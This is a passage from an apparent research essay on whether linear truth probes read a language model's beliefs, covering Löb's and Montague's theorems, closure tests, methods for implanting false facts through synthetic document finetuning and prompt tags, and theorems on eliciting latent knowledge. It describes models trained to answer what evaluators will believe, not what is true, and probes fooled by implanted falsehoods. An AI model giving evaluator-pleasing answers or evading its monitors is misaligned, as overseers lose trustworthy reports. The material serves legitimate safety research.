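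Levinstein and Herrmann suggest training probes on credences directly, using chances instead of truth values as labels. A prompt might describe a random draw from an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones. The statement "The ball drawn is purple" then gets the label 0.4. This would give the probe examples of well-founded uncertainty, which true/false labels cannot provide. But the probe might learn only to read proportions stated in the prompt. To find out whether it reads the model's credences more generally, a researcher would have to test it on claims whose uncertainty comes from what the model learned in training, and those claims have no known chances to use as labels.

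## Closure under inference and belief modelled on provability

Consistency limits which beliefs an agent can hold together, while closure (axiom K) requires the agent to believe whatever its beliefs imply. Provability-like commitment is the strongest form of this requirement. It treats an agent's beliefs like the theorems of a mathematical theory, which are all the statements that follow from its axioms. Logicians have worked out what such a theory can prove about its own theorems, and their results restrict which conditions a researcher can combine when choosing a probe's target.

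### Löb's theorem

The usual example is Peano Arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers. Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number, which turns "this is a proof of that sentence" into a claim about two numbers. Arithmetic can therefore express claims about its own proofs. Let □φ be the claim that some number codes a proof of φ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb formulated three conditions that □ meets, now known as the derivability conditions:

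- Necessitation: if the theory proves φ, it also proves □φ.
- Closure: the theory proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- Positive introspection: the theory proves □φ → □□φ.

In the puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987), the logician Raymond Smullyan reads □φ as "the reasoner believes φ". A reasoner who meets the three conditions believes every truth of elementary logic, draws every conclusion that follows from their beliefs, notices each belief they have, and knows all this about themselves.

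Suppose such a reasoner is considering a cure at a spa, and a trusted doctor says, "If you believe that the cure will work, then it will." The reasoner now believes □φ → φ, where φ is "the cure will work". By Löb's theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, the reasoner will then believe φ without any further evidence about the cure.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ: "If I ever believe this sentence, the cure will work." Gödel's diagonalization lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists in arithmetic. Each line of the table is something the reasoner believes.

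| Step | Belief | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | What ψ means |
| 2 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Step 1, necessitation and closure |
| 3 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Step 2 and closure |
| 4 | □ψ → □□ψ | Positive introspection |
| 5 | □ψ → □φ | Steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □φ → φ | The doctor's statement |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | Steps 5 and 6 |
| 8 | ψ | Steps 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □ψ | Step 8 and necessitation |
| 10 | φ | Steps 7 and 9 |

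In words, the reasoner thinks: "If I believed ψ, I would notice that I did, so I would believe that the cure will work. According to the doctor, it would then work. So if I believe ψ, the cure will work. That is what ψ says, so ψ is true. Now I believe ψ, so the cure will work."

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) writes the same proof with a □ in front of every line, which gives the theorem as a formula. Positive introspection then replaces necessitation in step 9.

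Smullyan interprets the theorem as a limit on self-trust. A "conceited" reasoner believes □φ → φ for every φ, which amounts to believing that they are never wrong. A "modest" reasoner believes □φ → φ only when they already believe φ. By Löb's theorem, every reasoner who meets the three conditions and can form sentences like ψ is modest, and so can be conceited only by believing everything. Likewise, Peano Arithmetic can prove □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it can already prove, even though everything it proves is true.

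### Why axiom D cannot be added

The usual logic of belief, KD45, includes closure, positive introspection and necessitation, so Löb's theorem holds in it once its language contains sentences like ψ. But KD45 also includes consistency (axiom D), which together with Löb's theorem leads to a contradiction. Let ⊥ stand for a logical falsehood, such as "it is raining and it is not raining".

1. ¬□⊥. An agent who believed ⊥ would, by closure, also believe both halves of it, which D forbids.
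2. □⊥ → ⊥. This is the same claim in another form, because denying a sentence is equivalent to holding that it implies a contradiction.
3. □(□⊥ → ⊥), by necessitation.
4. □⊥, by Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of φ.

Lines 1 and 4 contradict each other. Ahrenbach calls this the "Consistency Disaster" and shows that the standard logics of knowledge have the same problem. S4 and S5 include the factivity axiom (T), □φ → φ, for every φ. By necessitation and Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every sentence, including false ones.

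One could avoid the contradiction by excluding sentences like ψ from the language. Ahrenbach objects that people understand such sentences, so a logic without them cannot describe human-like agents. The objection seems right, and it applies to language models too, since English has the phrase "this sentence". Ahrenbach also argues that logics of knowledge already contain self-reference, because they define common knowledge through sentences of the form "φ, and everybody knows this". This argument is less convincing, because logicians routinely add common knowledge to S5 without contradiction. The contradiction comes from sentences like ψ, which make a claim conditional on the agent believing them.

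Ahrenbach's solution is to keep D and give up positive introspection, which removes step 4 from the proof of Löb's theorem. The alternative is to keep all three derivability conditions and treat consistency as a fact about the agent that the agent cannot prove. Necessitation applies only to what the agent can prove, so if ¬□⊥ is true but the agent cannot prove it, line 3 and the contradiction no longer follow. Arithmetic is an example, since mathematicians can prove its consistency, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they can do so only with methods that go beyond arithmetic.

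One of Smullyan's puzzles shows how an outsider can know more than the reasoner. On an island, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native tells a visiting reasoner, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If the reasoner did believe that the native is a knight, they would believe the native's statement that they don't believe this. They would also notice that they do believe it, so they would be inconsistent. A consistent reasoner therefore never believes that the native is a knight, which means the native told the truth and is a knight.

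We can draw this conclusion if we know that the reasoner is consistent. The reasoner can follow the argument too, but only as far as "if I am consistent, the native is a knight". If they added the premise "I am consistent", they would come to believe that the native is a knight, and so become inconsistent.

In *Languages with Self Reference II* (1988), Donald Perlis distinguishes two ways to read a theory of an agent's beliefs, either as the agent's own reasoning or as someone else's theory about the agent. A researcher with a probe has a theory of the second kind. When researchers check that the probe never accepts both a sentence and its negation, they test D as part of that theory, and the model does not have to believe that it is consistent. So a researcher can target provability-like commitments and still use consistency as a test.

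They should not also require the probe to accept "None of my beliefs contradict each other." In an agent that met the derivability conditions perfectly and could form sentences like ψ, that belief would be a sign of inconsistency. In a real model, a high score for that sentence would more likely show that the model does not meet the conditions.

### A probe's verdict is a predicate of sentences

In modal logic, □ is an operator that forms a longer sentence when placed in front of a sentence. A probe takes a sentence as input and returns a score, so "scores above the cut-off" is a predicate that applies to sentences, like "contains five words". A language with names for its own sentences can use such a predicate to form sentences that refer to themselves, which is not possible with the □ of ordinary modal logic.

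The difference matters because of a theorem that the logician Richard Montague published in 1963. Suppose P(φ) means that the probe scores φ above the cut-off. Montague's argument shows that P cannot have both of the following properties in a language that can refer to its own sentences:

- Factivity: if P(φ), then φ is true.
- Necessitation: if we can prove φ, then P(φ).

Let λ be the sentence "The probe does not score this sentence above the cut-off."

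1. Suppose P(λ). By factivity, λ is true, so the probe does not score λ above the cut-off. This contradicts the supposition, so P(λ) is false.
2. But this is exactly what λ states, so we have proved λ.
3. By necessitation, P(λ) is true, which contradicts line 1.

The argument doesn't use closure, consistency or introspection, so giving up any of these doesn't block it. It is a problem for Ahrenbach's proposal, whose belief operator avoids Löb's theorem but whose knowledge operator keeps both factivity and necessitation. If the language has the self-referential sentences that Ahrenbach insists on, a sentence meaning "I do not know this sentence" produces Montague's contradiction.

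An actual probe makes one mistake on λ, but there is no paradox. If it scores λ above the cut-off, it has accepted a falsehood, and if not, it has missed a truth that we can prove. Montague's theorem makes no practical difference for statements about cities or animals. It matters when someone promises that a probe accepts only truths and accepts everything provable, and the probe's inputs include sentences about the probe itself. An auditor could easily feed it such sentences when asking a model about its own monitoring, for example "The probe will not flag this answer."

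Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, argues that logicians were wrong to take Montague's theorem as a reason to avoid treating belief and knowledge as predicates of sentences. The paper's reasons are that consistent predicate treatments exist and that operators are no safer once their language allows self-reference. *Montague's Theorem and Modal Logic* also defends predicates, arguing that the theorem rules them out only with a further, non-trivial assumption.

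A predicate of sentences can consistently meet all three derivability conditions in a language with self-reference. Provability does, although the theory cannot prove factivity, the principle that whatever is provable is true. A probe aimed at provability-like commitments therefore has a consistent target even if its inputs include sentences about the probe. Targeting knowledge instead requires either restricting the inputs or weakening necessitation.

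### Testing closure on activations

To test closure, a researcher scores some premises and a conclusion that follows from them. Suppose a probe accepts that Munich and Dortmund are in Germany and that Athens, Paris and Beijing are not. By closure, it should also accept that exactly two of these five cities are in Germany. Poulis and colleagues ran a similar test of whether probes trained on simple statements also work on statements that take more steps to verify. They did not check sets of premises and conclusions.

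They used nine tasks. The right-hand column gives the layers, out of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at which a probe trained on a task starts to separate that task's true statements from its false ones.

| Task | Example | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | Early to middle |
| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle |
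| Counting in a list of two | Exactly two of Paris and Marseille are in France | Early to middle |
| Counting in a list of five | Exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany | Late |
| Two counts in a list of six | Of six listed cities, exactly two are in Germany and one is in Greece | Late |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late |
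| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Late |

All the factual tasks rely on knowing where cities are, so a failure on the harder ones is unlikely to come from missing facts. The wrong answers in the arithmetic tasks differ from the right ones by at most 10, so they are not obviously wrong. The team also tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and two Gemma 2 models, with about 2 and 9 billion parameters.

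Negation is the simplest case. Probes trained on single facts rank false negated statements above true ones in early layers but rank them correctly in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues traced this change to the two directions described in *Truth is Universal*. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that *Truth is Universal* analyzed, each accounts for about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction accounts for more. They conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing. So whether a probe handles negation correctly can depend on the layer, even with the same model and training set.

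From the middle layers on, probes trained on single facts also work well on pairs of facts. They do much worse on the counting tasks. Poulis and colleagues describe the results for lists of two cities inconsistently, in one place as an exception to this failure and in another as part of it. A list of two may not require counting, since the model can check each city separately, as it would for a pair of facts.

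Probes trained on a harder task still transferred poorly to even harder ones. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for one trained on lists of five. In arithmetic, probes trained on one operation did worse on two and worse still on three, and probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. Probes on the other three models also transferred poorly to the harder counting tasks.

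No choice of cut-off would help the failing probes much, because a score that ranks true and false conclusions almost at random cannot yield a set of verdicts closed under inference. But the probes' failure does not show whether the model's beliefs are closed. The model might not have derived the conclusion, or it might have derived it and represented it along a different direction.

Poulis and colleagues argue that the model can do the counting task because a probe trained on that task can recover the answer. But an AUROC of 0.82 means that the probe ranks almost a fifth of the true–false pairs wrongly, so the model may often miscount. Checking this would require prompting the model for its answers, which they did not do. They also acknowledge that harder statements are longer, that they read activations only at the last token, and that the model might encode truth in a way that a linear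 probe cannot detect.

Transfer in the other direction was sometimes much better. A probe trained on one-operation arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks, which cover subjects such as city locations. This suggests that the model represents the truth of simple facts and simple sums in a similar way. The signal is much weaker for harder statements. The truth direction accounts for 17% of the variation in activations for single facts, about 1% for lists of five, and 0.5% for three-operation sums.

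### How instructions change the result

Poulis and colleagues then put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the three simplest factual tasks, the resulting truth directions were nearly at right angles to the original ones, with a cosine similarity close to 0. Probes trained without the question also did much worse on single and negated facts when it was added, though only at certain layers. Different wordings of the question, however, produced very similar directions.

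In control prompts, replacing the question with a meaningless sentence but keeping "Answer:" also changed the directions, though less than the question did. Keeping the question but dropping "Answer:" left them close to the originals. The large change therefore appeared only when the prompt contained both the question and the cue to answer it.

The question also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts on the Llama models. With it, probes trained on one-operation sums averaged an AUROC of 1.0 on the three simplest factual tasks, and those trained on two-operation sums averaged 0.96. On the Gemma models, it mainly improved transfer from counting to simple facts. Transfer to the harder counting tasks remained poor with every prompt.

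These results make it risky to treat a single probe's scores as a list of the model's commitments. Adding "Is the following correct?" to a prompt can change the probe's scores, but it doesn't change what follows from the model's training. A fair closure test has to use the same prompt for the premises and the conclusion. Otherwise, the probe could appear to violate closure only because the different prompts changed the activations.

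### The problem of logical omniscience

A more basic objection is that no finite agent is closed under inference. An agent that was closed under inference and knew the rules of chess would also know whether White can force a win. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Smullyan admits that the assumption of closure is "highly idealized" and implies something like immortality, since there are infinitely many logical truths to believe. The possible-worlds definition of belief also requires closure, because axiom K holds in every possible-worlds model.

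One response is to distinguish explicit beliefs, which an agent holds, from implicit beliefs, which follow from the explicit ones. Ahrenbach attributes a similar reading to Hintikka, whose operator means that the agent could come to know φ from what it knows now. On this view, implicit beliefs are closed under inference, and chess players implicitly know whether White can force a win.

A probe can only detect what the model has computed, so its scores are at best evidence of explicit belief. The model also has to process a statement before a probe can score it, and it may work out whether the statement is true only while doing so. In that case, the probe shows what the model concluded on reading the statement, not what it believed beforehand.

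Another response is to limit the length of proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) replaces □φ with □ₖφ, meaning that φ has a proof of at most k characters. If φ → ψ has a proof of a characters and φ has one of b characters, then ψ has one of at most a + b + c characters, where c is a fixed overhead. Suppose a is 200, b is 300 and c is 20. An agent limited to proofs of 500 characters can prove both premises but may be unable to prove the conclusion, because the formula guarantees only that a proof of at most 520 characters exists.

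Löb's theorem still applies under limits of this kind. Critch proves a version of it for bounded proofs and applies it to two programs, each of which cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will cooperate. If the limit is high enough, both programs find the proof and cooperate, although dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists at first answered that each would wait for the other forever or until it ran out of room. The bounded theorem also means that an agent with limited resources still cannot safely adopt a general principle that whatever it proves is true.

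Bounded closure is a more reasonable standard for language models, because a model does only a fixed amount of computation for each token. If a model accepts φ and φ → ψ but not ψ, that counts against reading its scores as commitments, but failing to draw a conclusion that takes fifty steps does not.

The results of Poulis and colleagues fit this standard only in part. Truth does become readable later for tasks with more steps. But performance on counting dropped as soon as the list had three cities and hardly changed for four or five. If each step used up part of a budget, performance should have declined steadily as the list grew, so this looks more like trouble with counting itself. All four models were also small, and the probes read them before the models wrote anything. A larger model that can work through the list in writing might count correctly.

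(Logical induction, a method for assigning credences to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them, relaxes closure in yet another way.)

### Closure as a norm

Coherence can also be a norm that an agent ought to meet, even if it often fails to. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes irrational agents, such as people with contradictory beliefs, who fail to meet the norms that apply to them, from arational things, such as toasters, to which the norms don't apply. On this view, a model can have beliefs even if it misses many of their consequences, just as people can.

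Whether coherence norms apply to a model depends on what its internal states are for. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text is arational, because its states are supposed to help it match its training data. That data contains contradictions, so matching it well may mean being incoherent. If further training rewards truthful answers, the model's states are also supposed to be true, and coherence norms then apply. They acknowledge the objection that human raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

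They use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce to connect truth with coherence. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 in a sentence and 0.5 in its negation. Its inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances between its credences and the truth values, which are 1 for true and 0 for false. Changing the credences to 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, reduces the inaccuracy from 0.34 to 0.32 if the sentence is true, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it is false. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts are, so an agent that aims at accuracy has a reason to be coherent.

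To apply this to a model, Hofweber and colleagues ask it whether a sentence is true and define its credence as the probability of agreeing divided by the combined probability of agreeing and disagreeing. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, its credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The definition does not force the credences in a sentence and its negation to add up to 1, so coherence can still be tested. But it captures only what the model's answers reveal, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that it fails for a model that lies, which is the case where a probe is most useful.

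Treating closure as a norm also makes a failed test less informative. If researchers can attribute every failure to irrationality, no result could count against the claim that a probe reads beliefs. Some philosophers instead build closure into the definition of belief, so any failure shows that the state was not a belief. Bounded closure avoids both problems by fixing in advance which inferences the model should make.

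Even then, Hofweber and colleagues point out, a truth-trained model with contradictory beliefs may be reasoning badly, or it may have accurately learned the contradictions in its original training text. To tell which, they propose training models from scratch on text whose coherence the researchers control. They report that in similar experiments, the models' internal probabilities tracked how incoherent the data was, and they take this as support for the view that rational norms influence models. But a model that only imitated its data would show the same pattern. A model that became more coherent than its training text after researchers rewarded it for truthful answers would be better evidence.

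## Factivity and telling what is believed from what is true

Factivity (axiom T) is the condition that whatever is known is true. It concerns how an agent's beliefs relate to the world rather than to each other. Testing a probe for factivity is informative only where the model is wrong, as in the example where it believes the town bridge has five arches but the bridge has four. The probe should give "The town bridge has five arches" a low score if its target is factive, as true belief and justified knowledge are, and a high score if its target is non-factive, as plain belief and provability-like commitment are.

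No probe can be factive for every sentence. Imagine a world where the bridge does have five arches, as the guidebook says, but the training text is the same as in ours. The trained model, its activations and the probe's score would then be the same too. Since the sentence is true in that world and false in ours, the probe must be wrong in one of them. A probe can at best be factive on topics where the model has good information, and finding out which topics those are requires checking the facts.

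### What the labels record

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an early truth probe from labelled statements. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a small neural network with three hidden layers. They trained a separate copy on each of five layers of two language models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. To keep the probe from depending on one subject, they trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth.

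*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that the probe was right 71% of the time, compared with 53% for asking the models directly with five examples in the prompt. The review takes this gap as a sign that models hold information about falsity that their answers don't fully reflect. That may be so, but the comparison favors the probe because it was trained on a whole dataset of labelled statements.

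Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wanted a technique that determines whether a model believes a statement, but their labels record whether the statement is factually correct. To make belief and correctness match, they built their main datasets from simple, uncontroversial statements that their models very likely understood, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false).

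They also proposed a simpler way to find a truth direction, called mass-mean probing. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements, μ⁻, from the average activation of the true ones, μ⁺:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with score p = σ(θ·h)

A mass-mean probe's direction, θ, is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. If these averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then θ = (2, 0), and only the first coordinate of an activation affects the score. A feature that is equally common among true and false statements cancels out of this difference. Logistic regression can miss the truth direction when the activations contain another feature that is not at right angles to it, because it tilts the boundary to separate the training examples as widely as possible. "The Geometry of Truth" reports that mass-mean probes were about as accurate as logistic regression and that their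 directions had more influence on the models' outputs. But both methods use the same labels, so the choice between them does not settle what the probe measures.

Marks and Tegmark did rule out the possibility that their probes detect only likely text rather than true text. For sentences that place cities in countries, the correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text was 0.85. For the negated sentences it was −0.63, because the model still assigns high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that works on both sets can't be detecting probability alone. The same strategy would separate truth from belief, but it needs statements that the model gets wrong, which the curated datasets exclude by design.

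### Three descriptions that fit the same labels

The labels on such data fit at least three descriptions, because the statements labelled 1 are true, believed by the model, and judged true by the labeller. Almost all statements in these training sets have either all three properties or none of them. Statements with only one or two of the properties would distinguish the descriptions.

| Statement | Situation | True | Model believes it | Labeller judges it true |
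|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge has five arches | The model learned the guidebook's error; the labeller went and counted four | No | Yes | No |
| The bridge has five arches | The labeller used the same guidebook | No | Yes | Yes |
| This code is correct | The model has noticed a bug that the labeller missed | No | No | Yes |
| This code is correct | The model is right, but the labeller suspects a bug that isn't there | Yes | Yes | No |
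| The mayor lost the election | The election took place after the model's training data ends | Yes | No | Yes |
| This code is correct | Both the model and the labeller suspect a bug that isn't there | Yes | No | No |

Every label is somebody's judgment, so "judged true" fits all six rows. "True" fits only the rows where the labeller is right, and "believed" fits only the rows where the labeller agrees with the model.

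Belief and human judgment are harder to separate from truth than most features that correlate with it. A researcher can usually remove a stray word from a dataset, but in any dataset of settled facts, people will judge the true statements to be true.

### Teaching a model something false

A researcher can produce the case in the first row of the table by giving a model a false belief while keeping track of the facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and sorted them by how hard they expected each to be to implant.

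| Kind of fact | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Later than the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Earlier than the end of the training data | Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of one event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
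| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

They compared three ways of implanting a fact. In prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective one. In mechanistic editing, they changed the model's weights directly, for example to replace 350°F with 450°F as the best temperature for baking a cake. In synthetic document finetuning, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which the fact holds and had a language model turn it into news articles, textbook passages and papers. They then trained the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

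Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth, meaning how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. It has three parts:

- Generality is whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. They asked the model with the cake belief to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their usual temperature.
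- Robustness is whether the belief survives a challenge. They told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.
- The last part is whether the model's activations for the implanted statement resemble those for true statements.

Mechanistic editing did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents used it and usually defended it, except for some of the egregious facts. In tests on Qwen3-32B with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, no way of extending the reasoning consistently weakened these beliefs. Some results were mixed. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law applied it in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize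 a text that stated it.

They then trained an ordinary truth probe on the edited model, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, and confirmed that it also worked on Marks and Tegmark's statements. They gave the probe the true and false versions of each implanted fact, and counted the fact as implanted only if the probe got both wrong, for example by classifying 450°F as true and 350°F as false. Most facts implanted through prompts or synthetic documents passed this test, except the most egregious ones.

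If the target is factive, the probe failed, because it accepted falsehoods about baking. Its accuracy on general knowledge gave no warning of this. If the target is non-factive, the results for synthetic documents are what a good belief probe should produce, since the models also acted on those falsehoods and defended them. The results for prompting are less reassuring. Prompted models often dropped the false claim under pressure, yet the probe accepted it about as readily as a claim that models defended. The prompt may change what the model believes for the length of the conversation, or the probe may detect what counts as true in the present text, which would also include falsehoods a model asserts in a role.

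### Probes that look for the remaining difference

The ordinary probe's training data included no statements on which the model's belief and the facts disagreed, so Slocum and colleagues trained a stricter, adversarial probe on data that did. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. Each of the 60 facts had its own domain of statements. They trained linear probes on 59 domains to separate true statements from false ones, labelling the implanted falsehoods as false, and tested each probe on the remaining domain. They counted an implanted falsehood as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge if no such probe could identify it.

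Most of the implanted falsehoods failed this test, because the probes still separated them from true statements. The exceptions were all falsehoods that came from synthetic documents and were plausible given the model's earlier training. The probes missed every such falsehood about events after the end of the training data, and three of the five about earlier events.

The successes are encouraging for a factive target because they show that a model's activations can still separate truth from falsehood after its answers have changed. But researchers could find that difference only because they already knew which facts were false and labelled them accordingly. Where the model had no earlier information to contradict the new claim, the probes found no difference. We would expect this from the example of the two bridges. If all the model's evidence supports a falsehood, nothing in that evidence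 would cause its activations to mark the statement as false.

Slocum and colleagues note that implanted facts might look different to a probe because of how the model learned them, for instance because the synthetic documents use unusual words, so catching a falsehood does not show that the model secretly disbelieved it. The 20 implanted true facts were a control for this, since a probe that merely detected synthetic training would misclassify them. When the team removed this control, the probes caught more of the plausible falsehoods, so at least part of what they can detect is a trace of the training method.

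Some of that trace may remain even with the control. The team broke one adversarial probe down into simpler features and found some that respond to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text is. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, presumably because their writers kept presenting the false fact as remarkable. A direction that separates "surprising" from "normal" would catch many implanted falsehoods without detecting belief. So the adversarial result limits what one can claim for synthetic document finetuning, but it doesn't overturn the behavioral evidence that the models hold these beliefs.

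### False facts that hold only while a prompt states them

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for each fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model, usually based on Qwen3-8B, to believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag containing the fact it assumed. Then they put new facts in the tag. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and the model had to estimate the elevation of Canada's capital in meters.

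The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On tasks that require reasoning from the fact, the trained model sometimes came close to one trained on documents about that fact alone, but it abandoned the fact more easily when a user pushed back.

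The belief rate can understate or overstate what a model believes. A model that writes "according to the facts provided" counts as not believing, although people often cite a source for something they believe. This matters most for events after the end of the training data. Slocum and colleagues found such facts the hardest to tell from genuine knowledge, but here the model tended to attribute them to the prompt, which lowered the belief rate. The rate can also rise without any increase in belief if the model merely stops mentioning the tag. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge this about a further stage of training, in which they rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing it.

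They therefore also examined the model's internal activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle layers into words the model is disposed to produce. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared while the model answered. In the original model, a false fact in the tag raised this measure well above its usual level. In a model trained on documents about a single false fact, the measure still rose for other false facts, but not for that one. In the model trained to accept tagged facts, the measure was similar for false and true facts in the tag.

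A lens reading of this kind is no use for a factive target, because it gave no sign of falsehood for a false statement even though the model still had the correct information. Once Sutradhar and Roger removed the tag, the model trained with their chosen settings asserted the falsehood no more often than the original model did. For a non-factive target, the reading agrees with the behavior, which gives some support for calling the state a belief. But the belief comes and goes with the tag, so "the model believes φ" would have to mean that the model believes φ given a certain prompt. The absence of words for falsehood is also weaker evidence than a positive sign of acceptance, since a model that followed the tag without assessing it might show the same absence. By "believes", Sutradhar and Roger mean that the model behaves as if it believes the statement, and they make no claim of belief for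 facts about the model's own situation, where they measured only behavior.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In all these experiments the researchers knew the facts. Truth probes would be most useful when a model has information that its developers lack. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of getting a model to reveal such information in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. They wanted a way to train an AI to report what it knows, however it represents that knowledge internally. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and proved three main theorems about it.

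One example is an AI that answers questions about the weather using reports of measured temperature, rainfall and wind. Developers see the same reports, so they can check its answers about these measurements. Sunshine is latent, meaning that nobody has measured it. It affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to infer whether the sun was shining, but the developers can't directly reward it for being right about this.

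The definitions use two models of the world, M* for how things really work and Mᴬ for how the agent thinks they work. Suppose someone asks for the value of a variable Y, such as the weather, and the agent answers y.

- The answer is truthful if Y = y.
- The answer is honest if y is the most probable value of Y according to Mᴬ, given what the agent has observed.

Truthfulness is factive and honesty is not. A football referee who relies on assistants with an accuracy of 99% will occasionally make a wrong call in good faith, and that call is honest but not truthful. Honesty in this sense also does not require a yes-or-no belief that the answer is true. If an agent gives "sunny" a probability of 0.4, "cloudy" 0.35 and "foggy" 0.25, its honest answer is "sunny", even though it thinks the weather was probably not sunny.

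Theorem 4.1 states when the two conditions coincide. Suppose the agent's observations settle the value of Y, meaning that M* gives the true value a probability of 1. Then, above some level of capability, the agent's best guess is always right, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof builds on Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's result that an agent that performs nearly optimally under every change in its environment must have learned a nearly correct model of that environment. If the error in the agent's probabilities is below 0.5, the agent gives the true value a probability above 0.5, which makes that value its best guess.

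The referee doesn't meet the first requirement, because reports that are 99% accurate don't settle whether a player was offside. The model with the guidebook doesn't meet it either. Researchers in effect try to create the theorem's conditions when they train probes only on facts that a model surely knows.

Theorem 5.1 covers developers who make mistakes that an agent can learn to predict. Suppose they assume that every dry day was sunny and reward the AI for agreeing. On one dry day, the AI infers from the other measurements that the probability of sunshine is only 0.3. Its honest answer is "not sunny", but only "sunny" is rewarded, so an AI that maximizes reward will say "sunny". According to the theorem, every agent that is optimal under such training becomes an evaluation simulator, which gives the answers that its evaluator will believe. Random mistakes are less harmful, because an agent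 that can't predict them may still do best by being honest.

Theorem 5.2 covers developers who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose they train the AI only on days that were either dry and sunny or wet and overcast. Reporting the sunshine and reporting what the developers will conclude then get the same reward. The two reports would differ on a dry, overcast day, but training included no such days. If the training method does not favor some optimal agents over others, it may produce an evaluation simulator.

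The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and every question clearly refers to one of them.
- The agent is never wrong about what it directly observes.
- Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 hold for almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward, provided that the best way to answer depends on the circumstances and that an answer affects the reward only directly.
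- The evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world, which Friedl and colleagues themselves call overly optimistic.
- Theorem 5.2 requires the training method to be indifferent.

Theorem 5.2 depends most on the last assumption. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not establish how likely an evaluation simulator is. A training method that tends to produce honest agents would not be indifferent, so the theorem would not apply to it. Whether real training has such a tendency is an empirical question.

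### Whether a probe's labels bring the problem back

All three theorems concern an agent's answers, and the impossibility result applies to training that rewards those answers. The theorems do not cover probes, which read a model's internal activations without changing the model. Friedl and colleagues mention methods that look inside a model as one possible way of training honest systems.

But a probe also needs training, and its labels serve the same function as the reward. Suppose an engineer labels 100 pieces of code as correct or incorrect and misses a subtle bug in five of them, while the model detects all five bugs. Suppose also that the activations contain one direction for whether the model represents the code as correct and another for whether an engineer would judge it correct. A probe scores each piece of code 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which side of the probe's direction it falls.

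| Direction the probe follows | Agrees with the label | Disagrees with the label | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model considers the code correct | 95 | 5 | (95 × 0.105 + 5 × 2.303) / 100 ≈ 0.22 |
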